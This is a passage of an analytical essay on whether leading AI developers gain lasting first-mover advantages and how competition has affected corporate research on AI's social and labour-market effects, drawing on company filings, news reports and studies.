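Lieberman and Montgomery (1988), in *First-Mover Advantages*, count a pioneer as having an advantage only if going first lets it earn more than its cost of capital, the return its investors could get elsewhere at similar risk. They trace such profits to technology protected by patents or experience, early control of scarce assets, and customers who find it costly to switch, which are much the same sources that Askell and colleagues identify.

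Lieberman and Montgomery also explain why pioneers often lose. Followers copy the pioneer's research and sell to customers the pioneer has already taught to use the product. Technology or customers' needs may change, which gives newcomers an opening, and the pioneer may react slowly because it has invested in the old product and formed habits around it. They also caution that a pioneer's later success may have little to do with its timing, because firms often get to be first through skill or luck.

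Patents have mattered little in AI so far, and the scarce assets are mainly chips, electricity and researchers. Most people who expect a lasting lead think it will come instead from a feedback loop, in which being ahead makes it easier to get further ahead.

### Leads that grow and leads that fade

Suppose one developer is three months ahead, meaning that its rival needs three months to match today's best model. Each model cycle, the time between one major model and its successor, might multiply that lead by 1.2 if being ahead helps the developer improve faster, or by 0.7 if rivals copy quickly. Both multipliers are invented for illustration.

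| Model cycles completed | Lead if multiplied by 1.2 | Lead if multiplied by 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 months | 3.0 months |
| 1 | 3.6 months | 2.1 months |
| 2 | 4.3 months | 1.5 months |
| 3 | 5.2 months | 1.0 month |
| 4 | 6.2 months | 0.7 months |

If a month of lead earns the same profit in every cycle, the growing lead earns about 2.7 times as much as the fading one over the period in the table. The fading lead still earns something, so a race can continue without a flywheel. But without one, the developer has to win again with each new model, and losing once reduces its profit much less than it would with a flywheel.

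Luck can reverse an early lead. If the rival makes a discovery worth four months of progress during the first cycle, a lead that would have grown to 3.6 months becomes a deficit of 0.4 months. The loop then widens the rival's lead. A multiplier above 1 therefore favors whichever company is ahead when the loop takes hold, which may not be the one that entered the market first.

### Usage data and better models

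In the most familiar feedback loop, a developer records what customers ask its model, which answers they accept and what they correct. It trains the next model on those records, and the improved model attracts more customers, who provide more corrections.

*When Data Creates Competitive Advantage* (Hagiu and Wright, 2020) explains why this loop is often weaker than it sounds. A smart thermostat needs only a few days to learn when a household likes the heating on, so a company with ten times as many thermostats doesn't have a much better product. A collision-avoidance system, however, keeps learning from unusual situations on the road, and car makers care about small gains in accuracy. Data bring a lasting advantage when the company still learns something valuable from each additional batch, the lessons don't go out of date, and rivals can't get similar data or copy the resulting improvements.

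Knowledge work includes both kinds of task. Drafting a routine email is like the thermostat, because any leading model already does it well enough. Tax disputes are more like unusual traffic, and a developer could learn from accountants' corrections for years. Programming has plenty of rare problems too, but a computer can run the code and check the result, so a rival can create practice problems without customers. Usage data should therefore help most in fields such as law and accounting, where checking an answer takes an expert. But customers in those fields guard their files most closely, and OpenAI and Anthropic have promised business customers not to train on their data unless the customer agrees. Rivals can also pay lawyers and accountants to write and grade examples, or train on the leader's published answers.

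Hagiu and Wright distinguish learning that improves the product for everyone from learning that improves it only for the user who supplied the data. An agent that learns how a law firm names its files and which partner dislikes footnotes becomes more useful only to that firm. This makes the firm reluctant to switch, even if the developer never trains a model on its files. Better agents might weaken this lock-in, though, because a rival's agent could read the same files and quickly learn the firm's habits.

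### Revenue and computing power

In the next loop, revenue buys the computing power for a better model. The best public evidence on this loop is in the accounts Anthropic published in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which US law requires before a company sells shares to the public.

Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose from $376 million in early 2025 to $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to Parekh's summary of the filing (*AI*, 2026). Over the same period, its computing spending per dollar of revenue fell from $2.51 to 48 cents. Its quarterly computing bill therefore rose about sixfold, from roughly $0.9 billion to $5.6 billion, while revenue rose about 31-fold.

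The margin was thin, however. In the third quarter Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $17.0 billion. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) attributes the loss to $5 billion of computing power bought on short contracts. The company has also committed to spending $895.4 billion on computing in future years, or about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. It can pay for this only if revenue keeps growing quickly or investors keep contributing.

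Investors are also the main reason to doubt that this loop protects a leader. Parekh reports that Anthropic raised $110.8 billion in the first half of 2026, almost seven times its revenue for those months. A developer that is behind can also raise money if investors think it will catch up. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) put Anthropic in "pole position" in June but warned that the lead could be fleeting, particularly because Google planned to raise $80 billion for its own AI expansion. As long as investors will finance several developers, revenue gives the leader only a modest advantage in buying chips. If investors became nervous and financed only companies that could cover their own costs, the loop would matter much more.

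Some of the leader's money also goes to its competitors. At the time of its first filing, Anthropic had roughly $800 billion in commitments, including about $161 billion for Google's chips, leased through the chip company Broadcom, and about $115 billion for Google's cloud service. Part of what Anthropic earns from customers such as accounting firms therefore helps fund Google's competing model, Gemini. *Anthropic S-1* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a similar concern from The Register, that much of Anthropic's computing power depends on companies that are both its customers and its competitors.

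### AI that speeds up AI research

The third loop could produce the largest lead. A developer uses its best model to write code, run experiments and suggest ideas. This helps it build the next model sooner, and that model is a better research assistant. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes "closing the loop" as the point at which AI agents can build and train models themselves. The company says it hasn't reached that point and that reaching it isn't inevitable. It also reports that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter, on average, as they did from 2021 to 2025. That doesn't necessarily make research eight times as fast, since experiments still take computing power and someone still has to choose them.

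Even if AI does speed up research, that might not help the leader stay ahead. Suppose the leader starts three months ahead and its AI then makes its research 50% faster, so it completes 18 months of work at the old pace in one year. Its lead could grow or shrink, depending on how much AI helps the rival.

| Rival's research speed | Gap after a year, in months of work at the old pace | Time the rival needs to cover that gap |
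|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times the old pace | 6.6 | 5.5 months |
| 1.4 times the old pace | 4.2 | 3.0 months |
| 1.5 times the old pace | 3.0 | 2.0 months |

If the rival works at 1.4 times the old pace, the leader ends the year exactly as far ahead in time as it began, despite having the better research assistant throughout. If the rival works at 1.5 times the old pace, the lead shrinks by a third, even though neither developer has outperformed the other. When all developers speed up, their delays get shorter. The leader extends its lead only if its AI helps it considerably more than the rival's AI helps the rival.

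That is hard to arrange for a developer that sells its best model, because rivals can buy it or wait a few weeks for something similar. The developer could keep the model for its own researchers, but then it would lose the revenue that pays for computing power. The second and third loops therefore conflict. *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, counts this internal use as one of four possible markets for AI, alongside businesses, consumers and governments. The report warns that internal use could hinder transparency and create risks that governments would find hard to manage. It would also hinder impact research, since outsiders can't study the effects of a model they don't know about.

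Google DeepMind's statements have differed on how much recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors, contributes to its progress. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026) reported that the company had found no significant acceleration in its progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. A human still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company credited the unusually strong score of one model, Gemini 4 Argon, to more computing power and organizational investment. But in an interview that The News International reported in November, Google DeepMind's Koray Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains.

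Both statements could be true. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, a lab may need more and more help from AI just to keep a steady pace. AI would be a major factor in the gains without causing acceleration. A lab without such help would fall behind, but labs with similar models would stay close together. The October report deserves more weight than Kavukcuoglu's overall judgment because it rests on measurements. However, it describes only one company and can't rule out a sharper change later.

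### Who has overtaken whom

OpenAI had the clearest head start in recent AI. It released ChatGPT in November 2022, and one of its models had powered the coding assistant GitHub Copilot since 2021. Anthropic's revenue in 2023 was $41 million.

By 2026 Anthropic had passed OpenAI on at least two commercial measures, valuation and quarterly revenue. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026) reported that Anthropic raised money in May at a valuation of $965 billion, while Garfinkle (2026) gives OpenAI's latest valuation as $852 billion. OpenAI took in about $10 billion in the third quarter, according to The Next Web (November 2026), compared with Anthropic's $17.0 billion. Anthropic's revenue includes the full value of sales through partners, while OpenAI's does not. Axios reported in October that counting this way would raise OpenAI's annualized revenue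 from about $50 billion to $70 billion. Applying the same ratio to the quarter gives OpenAI about $14 billion, still less than Anthropic.

OpenAI was the first mover in chatbots and has kept a great many of its users. It reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, nearly four years after ChatGPT appeared. Google's Gemini app has passed 1 billion monthly users, but a monthly count includes people who open the app only once a month. OpenAI has, however, lost its lead in revenue, which now depends more on businesses and especially on programmers.

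Anthropic's rise fits Lieberman and Montgomery's account of a change in technology better than it fits a first-mover advantage, because OpenAI had been earlier with AI for programming. Assistants that completed a line of code gave way to agents that completed a whole task, and the change gave Anthropic, a latecomer, its opening. It released its coding agent, Claude Code, as a research preview in February 2025 and its "knowledge work agent", Claude Cowork, in January 2026, according to *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026). Parekh describes OpenAI, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI as following with similar products, and Axios credits Anthropic's position largely to its early focus on business customers, so one could also read its rise as a first-mover advantage. There could easily be another change in technology before anyone automates law or accounting.

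Anthropic soon had trouble keeping its own lead. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks it struggled in the third quarter because users disliked several of its models and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was impressive. Revenue still grew by more than 45% in three months, although it had more than doubled in the three months before. Customers evidently didn't leave in large numbers, but weak models seem to have slowed Anthropic's growth considerably within a single quarter.

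The companies' models are closer in capability than their revenues are in size. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score, and the best score has been rising by about 14 points a year. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026, five points above the previous best, or about four months of ordinary progress. Eight days after its release, Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it. OpenAI can't have built that model in eight days, so the two companies must have been working at nearly the same level for months. A tie on this index doesn't prove that the models are equally good at paid work, and that question remains open because Anthropic's twofold lead on the freelance benchmark was over the older GPT-6 Astra.

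Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, limit how long a developer can be the only one with an ability. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the best of them were about three months behind the leading models on average, and the gap is still only months long.

### Falling prices and loyal customers

A leader could be only months ahead and still earn a fortune if it could charge a high price during those months and keep its customers afterward. Charging a high price is difficult because prices fall quickly. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a task that costs $1 today would cost about 28 cents in six months and 8 cents in a year. Leaders also cut costs for their own customers. Anthropic told investors that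 Claude Opus 5.5 reduced customers' cost per task by about 40% compared with Opus 5, according to Rijo.

The effect on profits depends on what customers want. A company that uses AI to sort invoices has no reason to pay for a better model once a cheap one sorts them correctly. A law firm in a billion-dollar dispute may always want the best available. CNAS considers the split between these two kinds of demand a major uncertainty, because "good enough" AI that many companies can supply might take a large share of the market. If it does, being first to automate a kind of knowledge work would bring high profits for a year or so, then ordinary ones. To keep profits high, the developer would have to keep finding harder work to automate.

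The evidence on whether customers stay is mixed. The investment firm Menlo Ventures' *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update* found that only 11% of the companies it surveyed had switched AI suppliers in the past year, while 66% had moved to a newer model from the same supplier. PitchBook (2026), which analyzes private companies for investors, argued that a lead on benchmarks fades in six to 12 months but switching costs last longer. It put Anthropic's share of business spending on AI coding at 54%. But the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz reported in *How 100 Enterprise CIOs Are Building and Buying Gen AI in 2025* that 37% of the technology executives it surveyed were using five or more models, up from 29% a year earlier. Many customers therefore already use a rival's model and could give it more work without signing a new contract. But the same executives were finding it harder to change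 models once they had built agents around one.

Menlo also found that OpenAI's share of business spending on AI models had fallen from 50% in 2023 to 25% by mid-2025, while Anthropic's had reached 32%. Menlo is a large investor in Anthropic, which is a reason for some caution about its surveys, but the revenue figures for 2026 are consistent with the direction of the change. The leader changed even though few customers switched because the market was growing. A first mover with $50 million of a $100 million market could keep all of that business and still lose share. If the market grew to $400 million and the company won a fifth of the new spending, it would have $110 million, or 27.5% of the market.

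Loyalty therefore gives a pioneer little protection while most of the eventual customers haven't chosen yet, as is still the case in office work. Rijo reports that users of Anthropic's business product who don't write code spend less than $75 a month on average, which is tiny compared with a salary. Loyalty would protect the leader better once growth slows, as Anthropic told investors to expect. A developer that expects customers to be harder to win later has a reason to win as many as it can now, even at a loss.

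Overall, the record since 2022 fits a multiplier below 1 better than one above it. The revenue leader has changed, the best models are roughly tied, and followers can offer last year's abilities at a fraction of last year's price. The group of leading developers has been more stable than the order within it, perhaps because so few companies can raise tens of billions of dollars. The third loop is the main reason for doubt, since a strong version of it would be new and past leads would be weak evidence about its effects.

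### Why belief may be enough

A developer has to choose its speed before it knows whether a flywheel exists, and even a modest chance of one can make it hurry. Suppose winning is worth 10 with a flywheel and 1 without, and executives put the chance of a flywheel at one in five. The expected prize is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 1, or 2.8. In the contest model, these executives would put 2.8 times as many resources into speed as executives who were sure there was no flywheel, provided they had that many to move.

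In 2023, Anthropic was trying to raise as much as $5 billion. In a document for investors, which TechCrunch obtained, it predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". Several companies trained leading models in those years and kept overtaking one another, which counts against the idea of a single winner. But Anthropic's prediction allowed for more than one leader, and it's too early to judge whether a newcomer could still join them.

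The filing for the 2026 share sale contains a more specific version. On Mowshowitz's reading, closing the loop is Anthropic's core business plan, and the company warns that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't succeed. Anthropic amended the filing on November 2. According to the translation in *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, the new text adds that Anthropic may soon reach its own threshold for explosive progress driven by AI. The company bases this on internal measurements and on what it expects of its next models, and it doesn't think any existing model has reached the threshold. It also admits that it was once slow to notice that its research had sped up greatly.

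Companies have reasons to write such things whether or not they believe them. Claiming an uncatchable lead helps sell shares, and US companies list every risk they can think of so that shareholders can't later sue them for not disclosing it. Investors' behavior is a little more informative. Anthropic priced its shares at $83, above the planned range of $70 to $78 (Ingram, 2026, *Things to think about as Anthropic stock goes up and/or down*). Before the sale, some investors were discussing a value of $1.5 trillion or more, which is at least 22 times annual revenue at the third-quarter rate. Few people would pay that much if they expected rivals to compete away the profits within a year or two. But investors could be betting on a huge market that several developers share.

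The best evidence is probably what a developer refuses to do alone. Mowshowitz reads the filing as saying that Anthropic will host outside evaluators whether or not other companies do, but will slow its development only if the whole industry does. A company that expected to regain lost ground easily could pause for a few months without lasting harm. Anthropic does accept some limits. According to 凤凰网, it says it won't let Claude design leading models entirely on its own without effective human oversight, even if that becomes technically possible, and it is considering changing its Responsible Scaling Policy to guarantee this.

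Google DeepMind's October report suggests that the belief in a lasting advantage isn't equally strong everywhere, and OpenAI's leaders have said less in public about what they think a lead is worth. But one developer's belief can be enough to hurry the others, who have to respond to its speed whether or not they share its reasons. Executives who expect AI to take over much of AI research within a year or two will also think the next few models decide the race, before a three-year study of accountants' careers could produce results.

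## Has impact research grown or shrunk as competition tightened?

Executives who think the next few models will decide the race have a reason to cut impact research now. If many have done so, some managers will probably have admitted it, and staffing and spending on this research will probably have fallen as competition tightened. A Microsoft manager has admitted something similar. The figures on staffing and spending are incomplete, and most come from Anthropic.

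### The team that Microsoft closed

Microsoft's ethics and society team helped product designers apply the company's AI principles. The team was largest in 2020, when it had about 30 members, including engineers, designers and philosophers. A reorganization in October 2022 left only about seven, according to Schiffer and Newton's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams* (2023), an article in the newsletter Platformer. Most of the others moved to different jobs at Microsoft. The company closed the team in March 2023, a month after adding a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology to its Bing search engine.

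Platformer obtained a recording of a meeting in which John Montgomery, a Microsoft corporate vice president for AI, explained the October cuts to the team. He said the pressure from the company's chief executive and chief technology officer to get OpenAI's latest models to customers quickly was "very very high". A team member asked him to reconsider because of the harm Microsoft's products could do to society. Montgomery declined, saying the pressures hadn't changed.

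Companies rarely leave such direct evidence that competition crowds out impact research. Montgomery was speaking privately to the people affected, and he blamed the pressure to release products, not the quality of the team's work. The main rival was Google, since Microsoft had said that each percentage point of search market share was worth $2 billion in annual revenue. But reassigning about 20 people can't have sped up a company of more than 200,000 by much. The cuts may have helped more by saving time for product designers, who no longer had to answer the team's questions.

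Much of the team's work was closer to safety research, but some of it was impact research. In 2022 it warned in a memo that Bing's image generator could threaten artists' livelihoods by letting anyone copy their style, and it suggested blocking prompts that named living artists. Employees told Platformer that Microsoft began testing the tool in some countries without adopting this suggestion, while Microsoft said it had changed the tool before launch to address the memo's concerns. People who buy an image generator have little reason to ask for a study of its effects on illustrators, so a company in a hurry would probably drop this kind of work.

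Microsoft replied that it had increased the number of people working on responsible AI over the previous six years, both in product teams and in its Office of Responsible AI, which sets company-wide rules and survived the cuts. In May 2023 it put the total at nearly 350, of whom 129 did this work full time. Losing the last seven members of one team therefore changed the total little. However, most responsible AI work consists of checking products against the company's rules, so a company can add dozens of people to do that while losing the few who study how its products affect people who never use them.

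Other explanations also fit the timing. The final closure was part of 10,000 layoffs across Microsoft, and a company cutting costs may close such a team whether or not it is racing. Meta disbanded its Responsible Innovation team, about two dozen people who looked for potential harms in its products, in September 2022, according to The Wall Street Journal. Meta's revenue had just fallen for the first time, and it wasn't yet competing to sell a chatbot. That case fits the view that firms neglect this work even without a race. In November 2023, The Information reported that Meta had also broken up its Responsible AI team and moved most of its members to generative AI, which looks more like the Microsoft case.

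The Microsoft case is good evidence that pressure to release products can shrink this kind of team. It is weaker evidence about today's developers, which have much more money and face much more public scrutiny of AI's effects on jobs.

### How many people do the work now

The Verge reported in December 2025 that Anthropic's Societal Impacts team had nine people, less than 0.45% of the company's staff of more than 2,000. The team was still the most prominent of its kind among the leading developers.

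The Anthropic Institute, which took in the team three months later, started with about 30 people, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches internal think tank to study AI's impact on society*. Much of the apparent growth from the nine people in December came from combining existing teams. The 30 also included the Frontier Red Team, which does safety research, and the economics team, which does impact research but already existed in December and wasn't counted among the nine. If the Societal Impacts team hadn't changed size, the other two groups had about 21 people between them, so the number of impact researchers in March was somewhere between nine and 30.

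Anthropic's total staff grew quickly over the same period. It reached 5,300 by the end of September 2026, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*. To keep the share it had in December, the Societal Impacts team would have needed about 24 people:

9 × 5,300/2,000 ≈ 24.

The true figure is slightly lower because Anthropic had somewhat more than 2,000 employees in December. Even if the team had doubled to 18 in the following nine months, it would have become a smaller share of the company. There is no public headcount for the team in September, so outsiders can't tell whether it grew as fast as the company.

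Anthropic told The Verge that its public policy team, which like the Societal Impacts team deals with lawmakers and the public, tripled in size in 2025. Developers that mainly want influence can hire advocates instead of researchers, and advocates are less likely to discover something awkward for the company. We would need the Societal Impacts team's growth in the same year to know whether Anthropic favored one team over the other.

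The theory of competition for trust also roughly predicts a very small team when only one company competes. In the earlier example with a prize for trust, a lone developer wins with a token effort. According to The Verge, the team's work contributed to Anthropic's reputation for putting people first, perhaps more than any other team's did. If nine people can do that while rivals have no direct counterpart, Anthropic has little commercial reason to expand the team. It would have more reason if OpenAI or Google set up a team twice as large and just as candid.

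Anthropic probably isn't typical. It explains in its filing that, as a public benefit corporation, it must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and a stated public purpose. It also has employees who care about the mission, and Nolan notes a warning to investors that staff may lose morale or leave if they feel the company isn't living up to its values. The legal duty and the employees' feelings don't set a budget for impact research, but both make the research harder to abolish. Developers without that duty or such employees may well have done less of it.

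### What developers have promised

The largest sums are recent pledges. In May 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, committed an initial $250 million, though part of it is for supporting workers rather than for research. Anthropic followed in June with an initial $200 million. The timing could mean that the companies were competing for public trust or that both were responding to the same worries about jobs. In September 2023, Google's charitable arm had set aside $20 million for think tanks and universities studying AI.

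| Date | Amount or headcount | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | About 30 people | Microsoft's ethics and society team | In place |
| October 2022 | About 7 people | Microsoft's ethics and society team | In place |
| March 2023 | 0 people | Microsoft's ethics and society team | Closed |
| September 2023 | $20 million | Google's grants to outside researchers | Pledged |
| December 2025 | 9 people of more than 2,000 | Anthropic's Societal Impacts team | In place |
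| March 2026 | About 30 people | Anthropic Institute, including the Frontier Red Team | In place |
| May 2026 | $250 million at first | OpenAI Foundation, partly worker support | Pledged |
| June 2026 | $200 million at first | Anthropic; research share unclear | Pledged |

Adding these figures together would be meaningless. Only the Microsoft rows measure the same thing at different dates, and those figures fall to zero. The biggest numbers are the most recent, which suggests growth, but they are promises that could lead to research, job training or an advertising campaign.

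The available data have important gaps. US accounting rules require listed companies such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta to report their total research and development spending, but not how much of it goes to studying AI's effects on society. There are no well-known figures for such spending at xAI or DeepSeek. Since long before the current race, Alibaba and Tencent have run institutes that study technology and society, but outsiders can't easily tell how much of that work concerns AI.

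A company may do impact research even if its accounts give no figure for it. Two years after Microsoft closed its ethics and society team, the company's researchers published *Working with AI* (Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), which used 200,000 conversations with Microsoft's Copilot chatbot to estimate which occupations AI could affect most.

### The pledge beside Anthropic's costs

One of these pledges can be compared with the spending in Anthropic's October 2026 filing. Computing and infrastructure cost the company $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $2.334 billion a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that most of this computing went to research and development and that less than a third,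 by estimate, served customers. At least about $4.5 billion in six months therefore went to computing for research to improve its models.

The time span of the $200 million pledge is unknown, so any ratio depends on an assumption about it. The table below doubles the first-half cost to give an annual rate of $17.9 billion. Costs then rose steeply. *Anthropic*, a profile by the investment research firm Sacra, puts third-quarter costs alone at $9.863 billion, or $39.5 billion at an annual rate.

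| Years over which Anthropic spends the pledge | Spending per year | Share of computing costs at the first-half rate | Share at the third-quarter rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $200 million | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| 5 | $40 million | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| 10 | $20 million | 0.1% | 0.05% |

These are upper limits, because they assume the whole pledge goes to research. At the third-quarter rate, $200 million pays for less than two days of computing.

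This comparison can mislead, because impact research needs little computing power, and a developer that doubled its order of chips would have no reason to double its staff of economists. At $1 million per person, even $40 million a year would employ 40 people, more than four times the size of the Societal Impacts team in December 2025. Outside economists who rely on small grants would consider that a very large program.

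Comparing growth rates has the same problem. Anthropic's computing costs rose 3.8-fold in a year, so even if the budget for impact research had tripled, it would have shrunk by about a fifth relative to computing costs. The share of staff working on impact research is a fairer measure, since impact research and AI development both need people and executives to supervise them.

Anthropic could afford a much larger impact program if its leaders wanted one. The company held $122 billion in cash and short-term investments after its fundraising in May, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026), and the entire pledge is 0.16% of that. Sacra reports that in the third quarter the company also recorded about $2 billion of charges for matching donations, ten times the pledge. These were gifts to charity, not a research budget, and the company counts its charitable contributions as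 non-cash costs.

Jack Clark, who leads the Institute, has said he has "no concerns" about research funding, The Decoder reports. The head of a new institute could be expected to say this on launch day, but the accounts make it believable. If the race is holding back impact research at Anthropic, it probably does so by limiting executives' time, access to data or permission to publish, none of which would show up in spending figures.

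### What companies publish

Published papers offer a longer record than budgets do. *The Narrow Depth and Breadth of Corporate Responsible AI Research* (Ahmed, Das and colleagues, 2024) used more than 6 million peer-reviewed articles and 32 million patent citations to measure companies' part in research on AI's ethical, social and legal aspects. Most of its evidence predates the current race, so it is useful as history. Most AI firms did little or none of this research. Even leading firms published much less of it than of ordinary AI research, and less than leading universities did. Companies' patents also rarely built on it, which suggests it had little effect on products.

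If companies published so little impact research before 2023, competition could not have reduced it much. But peer-reviewed articles cover only part of what a company learns, and a count of them leaves out reports that developers post on their own websites, such as Anthropic's Economic Index.

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers the early years of the race. It draws on 9,439 papers on generative AI, published between January 2020 and March 2025, from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six US universities, including research that Anthropic and OpenAI had posted on their own websites. If half of a paper's authors worked for one company, that company got credit for half a paper. A keyword search and an AI model then picked out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, and the model sorted them into eight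 topics.

About 16% of the companies' papers concerned safety and reliability, compared with 12% of the universities'. But the companies concentrated this research on aligning models with people's intentions and testing them before release. Strauss and colleagues also searched for high-risk uses and effects after release, such as medical advice, misinformation and persuasion, and found them in only 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities'.

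The individual topics reveal more than the totals. Dividing the paper's counts by each group's total output gives these rates:

| Topic found in the title or abstract | Companies, per 1,000 papers | Universities, per 1,000 papers |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, including made-up facts and coding errors | 16 | 8 |
| Medical settings | 6 | 15 |
| Misinformation | 5 | 15 |
| Finance | 6 | 10 |
| Flattery, persuasion and addiction | 4 | 4 |

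Companies wrote about accuracy twice as often as universities did, and about misinformation a third as often. Customers will pay for a model that makes fewer mistakes, but the harm from misinformation falls mostly on other people. The pattern would fit companies studying problems whose solutions they can sell, which they could do without a race. The counts are small, with the companies' misinformation rate based on the equivalent of eight papers, and a keyword search can miss papers that use different words.

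The trend over time is less clear. Corporate work on alignment and testing grew quickly, while attention to bias waned. Companies gave low priority throughout the period to research on policy and on the social effects of products in use, so this research didn't fall from a high level when competition increased. Strauss and colleagues blame the gaps on both commercial incentives and the influence of people who worry most about AI causing a catastrophe. Such people might choose alignment over labor economics even in a company with no rivals.

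They also found signs that both companies and universities published less in 2024 than in 2023, with the steepest decline at Google DeepMind. They cite reporting that Google DeepMind may be holding back research for competitive reasons. This fits the view that the race affects publication more than spending. But output also fell noticeably at Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and the University of Washington, which don't sell chatbots. Some of the decline may therefore have another cause, such as databases that are slow to list new papers.

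The study has no category for jobs, which is its biggest limitation on that question. The nearest is a commercial category whose keywords include "hiring" and "recruiting", which would mostly catch papers about using AI to screen applicants. The data also end in March 2025, so they miss most of the work by economists whom developers have hired since, including OpenAI's study of 900 occupations and Google's ATLAS. A repeat of the study could find many more papers on AI and work but no more on misinformation.

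A company can study its users closely without publishing what it finds. The first *Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2023), led by researchers at Stanford, scored ten developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators. None of the developers disclosed much about its main model's effects after release, such as how many people used it or which sectors of the economy it affected.

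*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that companies' average score had dropped from 58 to 40 in a year. The drop overstates the change in behavior, because the researchers introduced new indicators and scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. But the use and impact of models after release remained among the subjects companies were most secretive about. The reports that OpenAI and Google published in 2026 would probably earn them some credit on this subject.

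Customers' demands may explain companies' scores in the 2025 index better than the race does. IBM, which trains AI models for businesses but isn't competing to build the most capable one, scored 95, far above the average. That fits the idea that racing makes companies secretive, but Midjourney, best known for generating images, isn't racing to automate law or accounting either, and it scored 14, the same as xAI. IBM's customers include banks and government agencies that ask suppliers for documents, while most of Midjourney's customers don't ask for them.

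### Why the figures fit more than one view

Suppose that Anthropic's Societal Impacts team kept its share of staff and grew from nine people to 24. That growth would be consistent with all four views, because they differ on how large the team would have been if Anthropic's rivals had been far behind. The last column below is invented.

| View | Actual team | Team with rivals far behind |
|---|---|---|
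| The race crowds out impact research | 24 | 40 |
| Competition brings impact research forth | 24 | 12 |
| Firms would neglect it anyway | 24 | 24 |
| The race changes what is studied and published | 24 | 24, with different projects |

Nobody can observe the last column, because every company that trains leading models has close rivals. Earlier years can't serve as a comparison, because public alarm about AI and jobs rose along with the competition. The team's growth from nine people to 24 is a sign of crowding out if alarm alone would have taken it to 40, but a sign that competition helps if alarm alone would have taken it only to 12.

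If the race discourages impact research by taking up executives' attention, that research should suffer most just after a scare. OpenAI declared its "code red" in December 2025, and in March 2026 a senior executive warned staff against side quests. The company's large study of jobs came out in April, and the foundation's pledge followed in May. There is no sign of a collapse, but most of the work on the study may have come before the warning, and a foundation can commit money without taking much of the company's time. A better test would be whether OpenAI's economists started fewer long projects that winter, which only OpenAI could say.

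Anthropic's history counts against the simplest version of crowding out, in which a company that is behind focuses only on speed. Deep Ganguli built its Societal Impacts team over the four years to December 2025, according to The Verge. For most of that time, Anthropic was far behind OpenAI in revenue and had strong reason to hurry. Microsoft was much richer than Anthropic in 2022, yet it moved most of its ethics and society team to other work that year.

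The founders' convictions probably explain more of that contrast than the two companies' positions in the race do, but those convictions may not protect the work indefinitely. When the team was founded, Anthropic was a small private company that could ignore its share price. It has since offered shares to the public and committed to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on computing, so its support for impact research will probably come under more strain in the next few years than it did in the last four.

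## Who else could do the research, and what would change the incentive

When a developer cuts its impact research, society loses less if universities, central banks or statistical agencies can do the same work. They already study how AI is affecting jobs, and have produced some of the most influential findings.

### What outsiders have learned

ADP, a company that handles payroll for US employers, has up-to-date records of who has a job. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses ADP's data on millions of workers to compare occupations that are more and less exposed to AI. It finds no sign of job losses across the whole economy. But between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the rest. Their employment in the exposed occupations is now 19% lower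 than if it had grown as fast as in the rest, up from a 15% shortfall in July 2025. The shortfall seems to come mainly from employers hiring fewer young people, not from more of them leaving or losing their jobs.

The summary *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* doesn't claim that AI caused the gap. The gap remains after excluding technology firms or adjusting for higher interest rates and remote work. But it shrinks after adjusting for education, some of the trends began before generative AI was widely used, and the gap is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys.

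The biggest gap in the data is that payroll records don't show whether an employer uses AI. Researchers therefore rate each occupation by how much of its work AI could do and, as Brookings explains, combine those ratings with employment data. Some of the ratings come from AI developers. Pamela Mishkin coauthored a widely used set while at OpenAI. Even the Stanford study, the leading one by outside researchers, depends partly on developers' impact research. Its 2025 version used Anthropic's Economic Index to tell where AI replaces work and where it assists.

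Critics challenged that version immediately, according to Fortune (2026). They included two Google economists, Iscenko and Millet (2026), who called its diagnosis flawed. Iscenko is the first-named author of Google's ATLAS report. The criticism may still be right, and the study's own caveats show that the study needed scrutiny. But a developer has more reason to fund a careful critique of unfavorable findings than of favorable ones.

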